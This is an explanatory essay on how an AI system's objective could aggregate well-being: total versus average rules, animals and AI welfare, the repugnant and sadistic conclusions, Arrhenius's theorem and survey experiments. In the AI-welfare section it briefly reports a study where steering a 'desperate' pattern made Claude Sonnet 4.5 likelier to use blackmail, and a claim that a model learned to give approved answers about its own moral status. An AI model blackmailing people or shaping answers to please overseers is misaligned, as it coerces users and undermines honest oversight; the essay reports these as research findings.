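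The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may just mean that a model is good at giving users what they ask for. The test is therefore a fairly direct measure of how a system weighs its user against others affected. It doesn't seem to measure a stable attitude to animals, because of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the outing-booking test and worst on the tractor-driving test.

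Stated opinions need a different test, because a model can write fluently about animal welfare without giving it any weight. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses the ANIMA benchmark, which pairs a conclusion in the animals' favour with one that acknowledges the same concern but goes against them. The two share most of their vocabulary, so familiarity with the topic doesn't help a model do well on the test.

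### AI systems

Anyone who counts animals because they can feel pleasure and pain has the same reason to count an AI system that can. The case against counting today's systems is that nobody has good evidence that they feel anything. Developers now look into the question, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists a model welfare assessment among its evaluations.

Asking AI models whether they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, doesn't settle much. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Opus 5 put the chance that it is one at 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos. After reading the draft system card and internal documents, it lowered its estimate to between 15% and 35%. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on an earlier model, argues that the model had learned to give approved answers to such questions. Designers can hardly weight a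 model's well-being by an estimate that depends this much on what the model has just read.

Other researchers look for states that function like pleasure and pain in a model, whether or not the model feels them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three such studies. In one, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part, and asked which conversation had made them happier. Larger models gave more coherent answers. Across 42 models, the answers correlated with ratings of single conversations on a seven-point scale, with an average correlation of 0.47. In another study, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to 171 emotions. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to use blackmail. But the model used the same patterns for its own character's emotions as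 for those of users and people in stories, as one would expect if the patterns represent emotions in text generally.

Williams concludes that tests of this kind don't yet separate pleasure and pain from mere preferences or role-play. Tagliabue (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment. The study found reliable correlations but left open whether these measure welfare. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such states are worth tracking anyway because they affect how safely a model behaves. That is a reason to monitor them, but not by itself a reason to count the models' well-being in the total or average.

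A designer who is unsure whether AI systems are sentient could count them in proportion to the probability that they are. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each with a well-being of 6, and a 1% chance that copies of some system are sentient, each with a well-being of 0.1 if so. Running 100 million copies adds an expected 100,000 to the total, more than the people's 60,000. The expected mean only drops from 6 to about 5.94, and it would stay there however many more copies ran, because there is a 99% chance that none of them counts. Since copies cost little to run, even a tiny chance of sentience can make them outweigh people under the total rule, which in the extreme can favour replacing people with software.

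### The dead and the unaffected

Under the total rule, the system can ignore anyone it doesn't affect, because they add the same amount to every option. Under the average rule, it has to count them if the number of people differs between options, because a new life raises the average only if its well-being is above the average for everyone else. If the scope is everyone who ever lives, that average includes the dead.

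If an average counts everyone who has ever lived, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy people were in the past. Around 100 billion people have lived and died. Suppose the 8 billion alive today have an average well-being of 5, and the couple expect their child's to be 6. If the dead averaged 4, the overall average is 4.07 and the child raises it. If they averaged 7, the overall average is 6.85 and the child lowers it. Evidence that the ancient Egyptians were happier than historians thought would therefore be a reason not to have a baby. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

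Tarsney and Thomas show that the obvious fix, averaging only over lives that the agent can still affect, can put an agent in conflict with its own later self or with another agent that has identical values. In their example, the agent must first create either a person with well-being 0, who will be dead before the second decision, or a person at −1, who will be alive after it. It must then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

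If the person at 0 has died by the second decision, the agent compares three people at an average of 5 with one person at 6, and creates the one at 6. Seen from the start, that gives an average of 3. If the person at −1 is still alive, three people at 5 give an average of 3.5 and one person at 6 gives 2.5, so the agent creates the three. Foreseeing this, the agent starts by creating the person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, to get an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Creating the person at 0 and then the three at 5 would have been better from both points of view, with an average of 3.75 seen from the start and 5 seen from the second decision.

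Grill's *The Sum of Averages* proposes averaging well-being within each period and adding up the results. Growiec and Prettner's "Millian" objective for an AI system has a similar form. Grill thinks the number of future people doesn't seem important, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. With separate averages, the well-being of ancient Egyptians no longer affects the value of having a child today, because they belong to a different period.

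Tarsney and colleagues reply that the objection still applies in other forms. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians of her time, whom she could never have heard of. If insects count, well-off parents should avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, so that their child makes up a larger share of its generation. Their most serious objection is a case in which the same three people exist in both outcomes, but in outcome B one of them is born a generation later and everybody is one point worse off.

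| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 21 and 31 (mean 26) | 30 (mean 30) |
| Second generation | 11 (mean 11) | 10 and 20 (mean 15) |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |
| Total | 63 | 60 |
| Mean of all three | 21 | 20 |

The sum of averages goes up by 8 although every life gets worse. This composition effect occurs because the person who moves was below average in the first generation and is above average in the second, so both averages rise. The total and the ordinary mean both correctly rank outcome A higher. Ordinary software could have the same flaw. If a company averages well-being among each month's new subscribers and adds up the monthly averages, it can raise its score by delaying some people's sign-ups.

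### What a large background does to the average

Tarsney and Thomas also prove that unaffected individuals can make the average rule behave quite differently from how its supporters expect. Suppose $m$ individuals at average level $c$ exist whatever the system does. Option X adds $n_X$ individuals whose well-being sums to $S_X$. The average over everyone is then

$$M_X = \frac{S_X + mc}{n_X + m} = c + \frac{S_X - c\,n_X}{n_X + m}.$$

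Call the last numerator $V_X$. It adds up how far each life in the option exceeds $c$, so it is the score that a critical-level rule would give with its threshold at $c$. Option Y has the same form. As $m$ grows, the denominators $n_X + m$ and $n_Y + m$ become almost equal, and the ranking comes to depend on $V_X$ and $V_Y$ alone. If $V_X$ is larger than $V_Y$, cross-multiplying shows that the average rule prefers X exactly when

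$$m > \frac{n_X V_Y - n_Y V_X}{V_X - V_Y}.$$

In the field example, suppose the background consists of animals elsewhere whose lives are neutral on average, so that $c = 0$. Then $V$ is 10,000 for the wetland and 6,000 for the sports ground, and the average rule switches from the sports ground to the wetland once there are more than 12,500 background animals. With a million, the averages are 0.0099 for the wetland and 0.0060 for the sports ground. If the background animals' average well-being were 1 instead, $V$ would be 0 for the wetland and 5,000 for the sports ground, and the average rule would favour the sports ground however many animals there were.

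Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the actual background population includes at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Counting each as a fraction of a person, based on a mouse's neuron count and a short lifespan, still leaves the equivalent of about $2 \times 10^{13}$ people. Small animals have short lives, so average well-being is probably close to zero and possibly below it. An average rule that includes these animals would therefore act much like the total rule in choices that affect only today's population.

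Their main application is human extinction. They assume ten billion people now, $10^{17}$ future people at well-being level 2 if humanity survives, an initial 50% chance of survival, and a background with average well-being 0. They then calculate how much the chance of survival must rise to justify lowering the present generation's well-being from 1.5 to 1, if the aim is to maximize expected average well-being.

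| Size of the background | Required rise in the chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 |
| $10^{13}$ | 1 in 8,000 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1 in 40 million |

With no background population, averaging blocks arguments from vast numbers, since the answer hardly depends on how many future people there could be. With a background of $10^{13}$, it blocks them only partly, and a tiny improvement in the odds justifies a large sacrifice. With $10^{20}$, the answer is almost exactly what the critical-level rule gives. The middle row's background requires counting only past mammals. The bottom row assumes a thousand alien civilisations as large as humanity's could become, which is speculation. If the aliens' average well-being were above 2, the average rule would count humanity's survival as a loss.

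A designer who chooses the average to stop vast numbers from dominating must therefore also exclude the background from the scope, and then faces the conflict between earlier and later decisions. A large background also lets outsiders manipulate the system. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, the Milky Way's inhabitants maximise the average and Andromeda's maximise the total. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with lives close to neutral and send proof, and the Milky Way's inhabitants would start to act as if they were maximising the total. An easier version might work on a service that maximises average well-being per account. Somebody could register millions of dummy accounts that score zero, and almost any new user with a positive score would then raise the average.

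## What total and average recommend when the number of people changes

A designer who has settled on a measure and a scope still has to choose between total and average if the options contain different numbers of people. If a life is good for the person who lives it and makes nobody else worse off, the world seems better with that life in it, as the total rule implies. But people who want the world to go well mostly want its inhabitants to have good lives, and few want more inhabitants just to make a sum larger. The average rule fits that attitude. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) names the ecologist Garrett Hardin as a supporter of the average rule, though *Population Ethics* reports that very few moral philosophers support it.

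### Harsanyi's two arguments

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi tried to derive an aggregation rule from the theory of rational choice under risk. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed list of people and makes three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Society ranks gambles in the same way, using some social score $W$. And if every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. It follows that

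$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i u_i + b,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $a_i$ is a fixed weight.

To see where the adding comes from, take two people, Ann and Ben, and two coin flips. In one, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and tails does the reverse. Each of them expects 0.5 from either flip, so both are indifferent, and society has to be indifferent too. Writing Ann's utility first,

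$$\tfrac12 W(1,1) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(1,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,1).$$

Rearranging shows that the social gain from raising both people's utility equals the gain from raising Ann's alone plus the gain from raising Ben's alone. Getting to a plain sum also requires assuming that people's utilities are comparable and that everyone counts equally.

None of this shows whether a larger population is better. The indifference assumption covers only people on the list, and someone who is missing from one of the options can't be indifferent between them. Applying the theorem separately to populations of each size gives $W_N = a_N S + b_N$, where $S$ is total well-being, but the theorem doesn't relate the constants for ten people to the constants for sixty. Setting $a_N = 1$ and $b_N = 0$ gives the total rule, and setting $a_N = 1/N$ instead gives the average rule.

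In his other argument, Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who chooses between societies without knowing who she will be. She has an equal chance of being each person, so her expected utility in a society is its mean utility. If she can choose ten people at 8 or the same ten plus five more at 6, she expects 8 from the first society and 7.33 from the second, so she picks the first. People therefore often read the argument as support for the average rule.

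That reading assumes that she will exist whichever society she picks. Suppose instead that there are 100 possible people, that she is equally likely to be any of them, and that not existing is worth 0. The society of ten gives her a 10% chance of 8, which is worth 0.8. The society of fifteen adds a 5% chance of 6, so it is worth 1.1. Her expected utility is the total divided by 100, so she follows the total rule. Rational choice theory doesn't settle which lottery she faces, and many philosophers doubt that non-existence can have a value for anyone. Both arguments also assume that the numbers used to describe people's choices under risk also measure how well off those people are, which the economist Amartya Sen disputed.

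### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total rule is the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). However good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better under the total rule. Sakamoto (2022) points out in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that the example doesn't need large numbers. If 10 is a decent life and 1 is bare survival in poverty, ten people at 10 have a total of 100, so 101 people at 1 are better under the total rule.

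Parfit also reached this conclusion without assuming the total rule, in what philosophers call the mere addition paradox. Start with ten people at 8.

1. Add ten more people at 4, whose lives are good and who take nothing from the original ten. It is hard to see how this could make things worse.
2. Move all twenty people to 6.5. The total rises from 120 to 130, the average rises from 6 to 6.5, and the inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement.

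Twenty people at 6.5 are therefore better than ten people at 8. Repeating the two steps in the same proportions doubles the population each round, giving 10,240 people at about 1 after ten rounds and about 10.5 million people at 0.13 after twenty. Each round seemed to be an improvement, so the last population should be the best.

The average rule blocks the argument at step 1, because adding the people at 4 lowers the mean from 8 to 6. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, instead deny that "better than" is transitive, so each population could be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. An AI system that ranks outcomes by numerical score can't reject transitivity, because the ordering of numbers is transitive.

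Others accept the conclusion. Michael Huemer defended it in 2008, and *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, by Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, summarises his reasons for distrusting the intuition against it. People can't picture very large numbers, and they are bad at seeing how many small values add up. They may imagine themselves as members of each population, which biases them towards the one with better lives. They may also hear "barely worth living" as "not worth living". The point about large numbers is weaker than it looks, since the conclusion is hardly more appealing with ten people and 101 people, which are easy to picture. The point about mishearing "barely worth living" is stronger, since some philosophers think that Parfit's own illustration, a life of muzak and potatoes, would fall below the neutral level.

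Zuber and colleagues' 2021 paper is a joint statement by 29 authors, including defenders of several rival rules. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research on population ethics. They don't jointly endorse the conclusion or the total rule, and they disagree about why the conclusion shouldn't disqualify a theory. Some think it is true. Others think a population large enough to make it matter may never be possible, so the rival rules could agree on every choice anyone actually faces. Another argument is that rejecting the total rule doesn't help much, since a large and badly off background population can make the average rule favour many barely good lives too.

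The statement is evidence of what specialists think, not a proof. It has unusual support from Parfit, who spent decades looking for a theory that avoided the conclusion but late in life called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake. He wrote that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

### Two tests of the average rule

In a world that is already terrible, the average rule can favor adding more lives of suffering. Suppose the only person alive is at −100, a life of excruciating suffering. Adding a million people at −99.9 raises the mean to about −99.9, so the average rule counts it as an improvement, although it creates a million lives of almost equal torment. The total falls from −100 to −99,900,100.

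*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) quotes Parfit's version, in which people must decide whether to have children. Sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. They truthfully tell their victims that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. The average rule implies that the victims ought to have children.

The average rule can also favour adding a bad life over adding good ones, which Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. If we start again with ten people at 8, adding one miserable person at −10 gives a mean of 70/11, or 6.36, while adding fifty people with good lives at 6 gives a mean of 380/60, or 6.33. The average rule therefore ranks adding the one person higher. The total rule ranks adding the fifty higher, because the totals are 70 and 380. The average rule gives the same ranking whenever the number of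 people added at 6 is above 45.

A defender of the average rule can reply that both additions lower the mean from 8, so the rule recommends adding nobody if that is possible. This is a fair reply when the existing people are doing well. It doesn't help if some addition is unavoidable, or in the world where the mean is −100, because there the rule ranks adding miserable people above adding nobody.

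Under the average rule, a larger population is never better because of its size, even when everyone is thriving. One person with a well-being of 10 is better than ten billion people at 9.99. Few people would defend that conclusion, which explains much of the interest in rules between the average and the total.

### Critical-level and variable-value rules

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed amount $c$, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding it up. The score is $S - cN$, where $S$ is total well-being and $N$ is the number of people. An extra life improves the outcome only if its well-being is above $c$. Lives barely worth living fall below $c$, so no number of them can score higher than a small, thriving population.

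Variable-value rules instead make each additional person matter less than the one before. In the version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, the score is $f(N)M$, where $M$ is the mean and

$$f(N) = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{N-1} = \frac{1-k^N}{1-k}, \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

When the population $N$ is small, $f(N)$ is close to $N$ and the rule behaves like the total. As $N$ grows, $f(N)$ levels off at $1/(1-k)$, which is 10 when $k = 0.9$, and the rule behaves more and more like the average.

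Here is how the four rules score the ten people at 8, three ways of adding to them, and a large population at 1:

| Rule | Ten at 8 | Ten at 8, one at −10 | Ten at 8, fifty at 6 | Ten at 8, fifty at 1 | 10,240 at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 | 70 | 380 | 130 | 10,240 |
| Average | 8 | 6.36 | 6.33 | 2.17 | 1 |
| Critical level of 2 | 60 | 48 | 260 | 10 | −10,240 |
| Ng's rule, $k = 0.9$ | 52.1 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 10.0 |

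The critical-level rule and Ng's rule both rank the ten people at 8 above the 10,240 at 1, and both favour adding fifty people at 6 over adding one at −10. In these two comparisons they do better than either classic rule. But if the fifty newcomers are at 1 instead of 6, both rules favour adding the one person at −10.

Under the critical-level rule, each life at 1 counts as −1 and the life at −10 counts as −12, so more than twelve barely good lives are worse than the one miserable life. Arrhenius shows that this extends to whole populations. Ten people at −10 score −120 and 130 people at 1 score −130, so a world where everybody's life is bad can rank above one where everybody's life is good.

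Changing the critical level replaces one problem with another. A large enough population just above the level can still rank above a small one that is much better off, which resembles the repugnant conclusion. With $c = 2$, 601 people at 2.1 score 60.1 and rank above the ten at 8, who score 60. A designer could raise $c$ to 6 so that only very good lives count in favour of a larger population, but then one person at exactly 6 scores 0 and ranks above a billion people at 5.9, who score −100 million.

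Ng's rule also has the faults of the average when populations are large. If a thousand people are at −100, adding a thousand more at −99.9 raises the score from −1,000 to −999.5. Ng grants that adding good lives can lower the score, and suggests setting $k$ close to 1 so that this happens only in less compelling cases. Arrhenius replies that the rule then behaves more like the total. With $k = 0.999$, for example, the ten people at 8 score about 80 and the 10,240 people at 1 score about 1,000.

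The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a version in which adding a good life never makes things worse. It ranks the good lives from best to worst, counts the best in full, multiplies the next by $k$, the next by $k^2$ and so on. It treats bad lives the same way, starting from the worst. But the rule can favor inequality. With $k = 0.5$, two people at 8 score 8 + 4 = 12, while one at 10 and one at 5 score 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. The second pair scores higher despite having a lower total, a lower average and more inequality. This is why Sider didn't advocate the rule.

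Another repair replaces the single critical level with a range, and counts one outcome as better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 2. Adding fifty people at 1 beats adding one at −10 by 130 to 70 if $c$ is 0, but loses by 10 to 48 if $c$ is 2, so neither addition is better. The rule avoids both the sadistic and the repugnant conclusions, but only by leaving some outcomes unranked. It also can't rank ten people at 8 above 10,240 people at 1, though most critics of the total rule wanted that ranking. A system with this objective would need another way to choose between unranked outcomes.

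### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

These failures aren't bad luck. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by well-being can meet all of the following conditions:

1. **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing people, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
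3. **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number $n$, adding $n$ people with very good lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding $n + 1$ people with lives barely worth living.
4. **No repugnant conclusion.** Some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living.
5. **No sadistic conclusion.** Adding people with good lives is always at least as good as adding people with bad lives.
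6. **No anti-egalitarian conclusion.** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

A numerical example shows how they conflict. Suppose that lives at levels between 0 and 1 are barely worth living, that ten people at 8 are good enough to satisfy condition 4, and that $n$ in condition 3 is ten. If the true figures are higher, the same steps work with more people.

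The population of ten people at 8 is at least as good as one of 2,010 people at 0.4, or the repugnant conclusion would follow. The population of 2,010 is in turn at least as good as one of the same size with ten people at 8 and 2,000 at 0.3, because the latter is unequal and averages only 0.34. So adding 2,000 people at 0.3 to the original ten doesn't improve on the ten alone.

Now go down this table, in which each row compares a population with the one in the row below:

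| Population | Compared with the row below | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at 8 and 11 at 0.5 | At least as good | Addition |
| 10 at 8 and 2,000 at 0.3 | Better | Dominance |
| 2,010 at 0.2 | At least as good | No anti-egalitarian conclusion |
| 20 at 8 and 1,990 at 0.1 | At least as good | No sadistic conclusion |
| 20 at 8 and 1 at −0.1 | At least as good as the top row | Minimal non-extreme priority |

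The comparison in the top row holds whether or not adding the 11 people to the ten is bad. If it is bad, adding 2,000 people who are worse off is at least as bad. If it isn't bad, the result is at least as good as the ten alone, and the ten alone are at least as good as the ten with the 2,000.

The bottom row leads back to the top, so the population in the top row would have to be better than itself. A numerical score can't rank populations in a circle. Any formula a developer writes for an AI system therefore breaks at least one condition, and the developer has to choose which.

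The total rule breaks condition 4, since it ranks 2,010 people at 0.4 (a total of 804) above the ten at 8 (a total of 80). The average rule, the critical-level rule and Ng's rule all break condition 5. The average rule, for instance, ranks the 20 people at 8 with one person at −0.1 (a mean of 7.61) above the same 20 with 1,990 people at 0.1 (a mean of 0.18). Sider's rule breaks condition 6. The proof doesn't cover the critical-range rule, because it assumes that any two populations can be ranked and that rule leaves some pairs unranked.

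Defenders of the total rule see the theorem as support, because their rule violates only one of its conditions, which they had already accepted giving up. Arrhenius's later paper, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), makes this defense harder. It uses a condition slightly stronger than avoiding the very repugnant conclusion, that a population with many terrible lives and a vast number of barely good ones can be better than a population of very good lives. The total rule implies this conclusion. For example, a hundred people at −10 and 1,100 people at 1 total 100, which beats ten people at 8, who total 80. Someone who can accept a large population of barely good lives may find it much harder to accept that enough of them would justify the hundred terrible ones.

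One can also deny that excellent lives and barely good lives can be measured on a single numerical scale. If no number of barely good lives adds up to one excellent life, the averages in the example make no sense and the argument cannot proceed. But then even a tiny increase in the chance of one more excellent life outweighs any number of barely good ones, which is hard to accept when every decision carries some risk. Eckersley, who brought the theorem into the literature on AI, took the theorem as a reason to give AI systems uncertain objectives.

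### Avoiding both conclusions, at a price

If the repugnant and sadistic conclusions are the ones that matter, a rule can avoid both. Sakamoto constructs one that also treats everyone alike, never counts a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as a loss (as long as it doesn't reverse their positions), and always counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. The score is

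$$V = f\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(w_i)\right) + G.$$

Here $g$ rises with well-being at a constant or decreasing rate, and $g(0) = 0$. The function $f$ always rises but never exceeds some upper bound. If every life is above zero, $G$ is the geometric mean of the well-being levels, which is the $N$th root of their product. Otherwise, $G$ is 0.

The bound on $f$ prevents huge numbers of barely good lives from outscoring a few very good ones, and $G$ raises the score of populations in which everyone does well. For example, let $g(w) = w$ and $f(x) = 10(1 - e^{-x/100})$, which is bounded by 10. Ten people at 8 score 5.5 + 8 = 13.5. People at 1 can never score more than 10 + 1 = 11, however many there are, so there is no repugnant conclusion. Adding fifty people at 1 to the ten gives 7.3 + 1.4 = 8.7. Adding one person at −10 instead gives only 5.0, because $G$ drops to 0, so there is no sadistic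 conclusion either.

The rule has a drawback when somebody's life is exactly neutral. A trillion people at 8 score 18. Adding one person at 0 lowers the score to 10, below that of the original ten people alone. No improvement to the other trillion lives can make up for this, since $f$ is already at its bound and $G$ stays at 0. If the extra person were at 0.001, the score would still be about 18. A designer would therefore have to locate the neutral level exactly, which no existing measure of well-being comes close to allowing.

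Sakamoto calls the results "unacceptable" and proves that the problem isn't limited to this formula. If a rule avoids both conclusions, favours equality at least minimally, and has rankings that don't change abruptly when well-being levels change slightly, then it implies that adding one neutral life to some thriving population makes it worse in a way that nothing can make up for. Allowing abrupt changes leads to a rule that ranks populations by their bad lives first and uses good lives only to break ties, so one slightly bad life outweighs any amount of happiness.

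Much of the remaining disagreement is about independence, the principle that the ranking of two additions shouldn't depend on who else exists. Suppose adding a life at some level $c$ makes one population neither better nor worse. By independence, the same is true for every other population, so the rule has a single critical level for every situation. Enough lives slightly above that level will then rank above any given population. The total and critical-level rules satisfy independence and have this result. The average rule and Ng's rule violate independence, so under them the happiness of ancient Egyptians can affect whether it is better to have a child today.

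### What experiments on intuitions found

The arguments so far depend heavily on philosophers' intuitions, so it is worth knowing whether other people share them. Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with participants in the United States. The samples add up to 4,776 people, of whom 4,191 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed checks or rejected the assumptions. (The abstract gives 5,776, which seems to be a slip.)

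Participants cared about both total and average well-being. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. They preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000 equally happy people, with a mean answer of 5.12, while someone who cared only about the average would have answered 4. But they also preferred 4,000 people at +60 to 6,000 people at +40, even though the totals are the same, with a mean of 2.35 in favour of the smaller group. Between one billion and ten billion equally happy people, they leaned slightly towards one billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages.

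Another experiment, with 461 people in the final sample, compared civilisations that the two rules rank differently. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at +100, the top of the scale. When the other had 100,000 people, participants on average favoured the larger civilisation if its people were at +90, were roughly indifferent at +70, and favoured the smaller one at +50. They still favoured the smaller one when the larger had a billion people at +50, which gave it 500,000 times the total well-being.

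In an experiment that closely resembles the world at −100, 482 participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 plus 1,000 more at −90. On average, they leaned towards the larger population, which is also better under the average rule. But when the researchers asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people is good or bad if they are less unhappy than average, the same participants said it was bad. Few participants held either view strictly. Depending on how well off the added people were, 17% to 40% gave the most extreme answer in favour of the average, and 7% to 16% gave the most extreme answer in favour of the total.

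In both experiments, the researchers told some participants to answer intuitively and others to think hard. Those told to think hard gave answers closer to what the total recommends. In the choice involving 100,000 people at +70, their mean answer was 4.21, compared with 3.51 for those answering intuitively. This could be because reflection reveals what is wrong with the average. It could also be because the question stated each population's level of well-being, while participants had to multiply to find the total. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised that they were equal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that if totals were easier to read off than averages, the effect might disappear or reverse.

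The scale also confused some people. In the experiment with the 1,000 people at +100, the researchers excluded 159 of 622 recruits for misunderstanding what level 0 meant, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. To someone who reads the scale that way, +50 is a mediocre life, and a billion such lives are much less attractive. Including these people didn't change the pattern of results, but anyone who plans to add up well-being scores has reason to worry that respondents will misread the neutral level, as a quarter of this sample did.

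In other experiments, participants rejected the person-affecting intuition that creating happy people is neutral. They thought adding a person at +100 to a world of neutral people improved it about as much as adding a person at −100 worsened it. But participants gave suffering more weight when they judged whole populations. Even when told that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, they said on average that about 62% of people would have to be happy for the population's existence to be good, although the most common answer was 51%.

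The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the study. Summing them up, David Reinstein calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. The study weakens arguments that rely on a judgment being obvious. Philosophers often reject the average rule because it can favour adding tormented people to a tormented world, which they consider obviously no improvement. Yet many participants chose the larger population when they saw the two side by side. The study can't show which rule is right, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

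The format of the question also matters to developers who train AI systems on people's judgements. Their data will lean towards the average if they collect side-by-side comparisons of populations like these, and towards the total if they ask the same people about general principles.

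## Combining the interests of a fixed group of people

When every option contains the same people, the sum and the mean rank the options identically, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them. The designer must still decide how much extra weight to give the worst-off. Suppose an AI system must choose between a plan that leaves three people at well-being levels of 9, 9 and 0 and a plan that leaves all three at 5. The first plan has the higher total, 18 to 15, and the higher mean, 6 to 5. Many people would still choose the second, because the third person does so much better under it.

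### From the sum to the minimum

Economists often use a family of rules with one parameter, $\alpha$, for how strongly the rule dislikes inequality:

$$W_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln w_i.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the sum of everyone's levels, and setting it to 1 gives the sum of their logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as the product of the levels. Ranking by the product is called the Nash rule, after John Nash, who derived it from a theory of bargaining. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the ranking approaches the maximin rule, which compares options only by the level of whoever is worst off.

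| Rule | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 2 | 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha = 0$) | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Sum of square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 6 | 7.41 | 6.71 |
| Product ($\alpha = 1$) | 0 | 162 | 125 |
| Minimum ($\alpha \to \infty$) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

A slight aversion to inequality, with $\alpha$ above about 0.31, is enough to rank 5, 5, 5 above 9, 9, 0. If the third person is at 2 instead of 0, $\alpha$ has to be above about 1.33, so the product ranks the unequal plan higher, while the minimum still ranks the equal one higher.

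Ranking outcomes by the minimum well-being is hard to defend as a complete rule. It ranks an outcome where three people each have a well-being of 0.1 above one where they have 9, 9 and 0, although two people each lose 8.9 so that the third can gain 0.1.

The rules also require different things of the well-being scale. For a fixed group, the sum requires only comparable units. The minimum requires comparable levels, because it has to identify who is worst off. The product requires neither. If Ann doubles all her numbers, every option's product doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the product does depend on where zero is set. Adding 6 to everybody's level turns the two plans into 15, 15, 6 and 11, 11, 11, with products of 1,350 and 1,331, so the unequal plan now ranks higher. Negative levels also make the product unreliable, since two people at −5 multiply to +25. In Nash's theory, zero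 is what each person gets if the bargaining fails. A designer who uses the product has to choose an equivalent baseline.

### Priority weighting and its trouble with risk

Priority weighting gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is. Every rule in the family with $\alpha$ above 0 does this. With square roots, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17.

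Priority weighting favours a poor person over a rich one even when both would gain the same amount of well-being. This differs from the familiar point that money does more for the poor, which the total rule already covers, since it gives £100 to the poor person if that would raise her well-being more than the rich person's. Priority weighting also gives no weight to equality for its own sake. Going from well-being levels of 9, 9, 0 to 0, 0, 0 makes everyone equal but benefits nobody, and the square-root score falls from 6 to 0.

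The main objection concerns risk. Suppose a decision affects only Ann. She can have a well-being of 4 for certain, or a coin flip between 9 and 0, which has an expected value of 4.5. If the well-being scale is right, the flip is better for her. The square-root rule scores the certain 4 at 2 and the flip at 1.5, so it ranks the flip lower. Giving priority to the worse off therefore goes against Ann's interests here, even though the decision raises no question of fairness to others.

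A designer could instead apply the square root to each person's expected well-being, which lets Ann have her coin flip. But the system may then choose a gamble even though it ranks every possible result below a certain alternative. Suppose Ann and Ben can either have 4 each for certain or flip a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 0. Each expects 4.5 from the coin, so it scores $2\sqrt{4.5} = 4.24$ and beats the certain option, which scores 4. However the coin lands, though, the result scores only 3.

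Harsanyi's aggregation theorem already implied a conflict like this, because it rules out a curved formula. Supporters of priority weighting usually accept the first problem and reply that what matters morally is how people's lives turn out, not how good their chances were. The conflict is smaller if the system applies the weighting to whole lives instead of single decisions. If Ann faces a hundred independent flips between 0.09 and 0, she will probably end up close to 4.5, and the square-root rule ranks that above a certain 4. A system that takes the square root separately at each flip will turn down all hundred in favor of a certain 0.04 each time.

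Another objection is that nobody knows how large the weight should be, and no measurement of well-being can settle the question. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a small gain for someone at level 1 counts 3 times as much as the same gain for someone at level 9. It counts 9 times as much if $\alpha$ is 1, and 81 times as much if $\alpha$ is 2.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

Developers who train language models on raters' comparisons of answers also combine people's interests, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. They pool all the raters' choices without tracking who made which, then fit a score to each answer.

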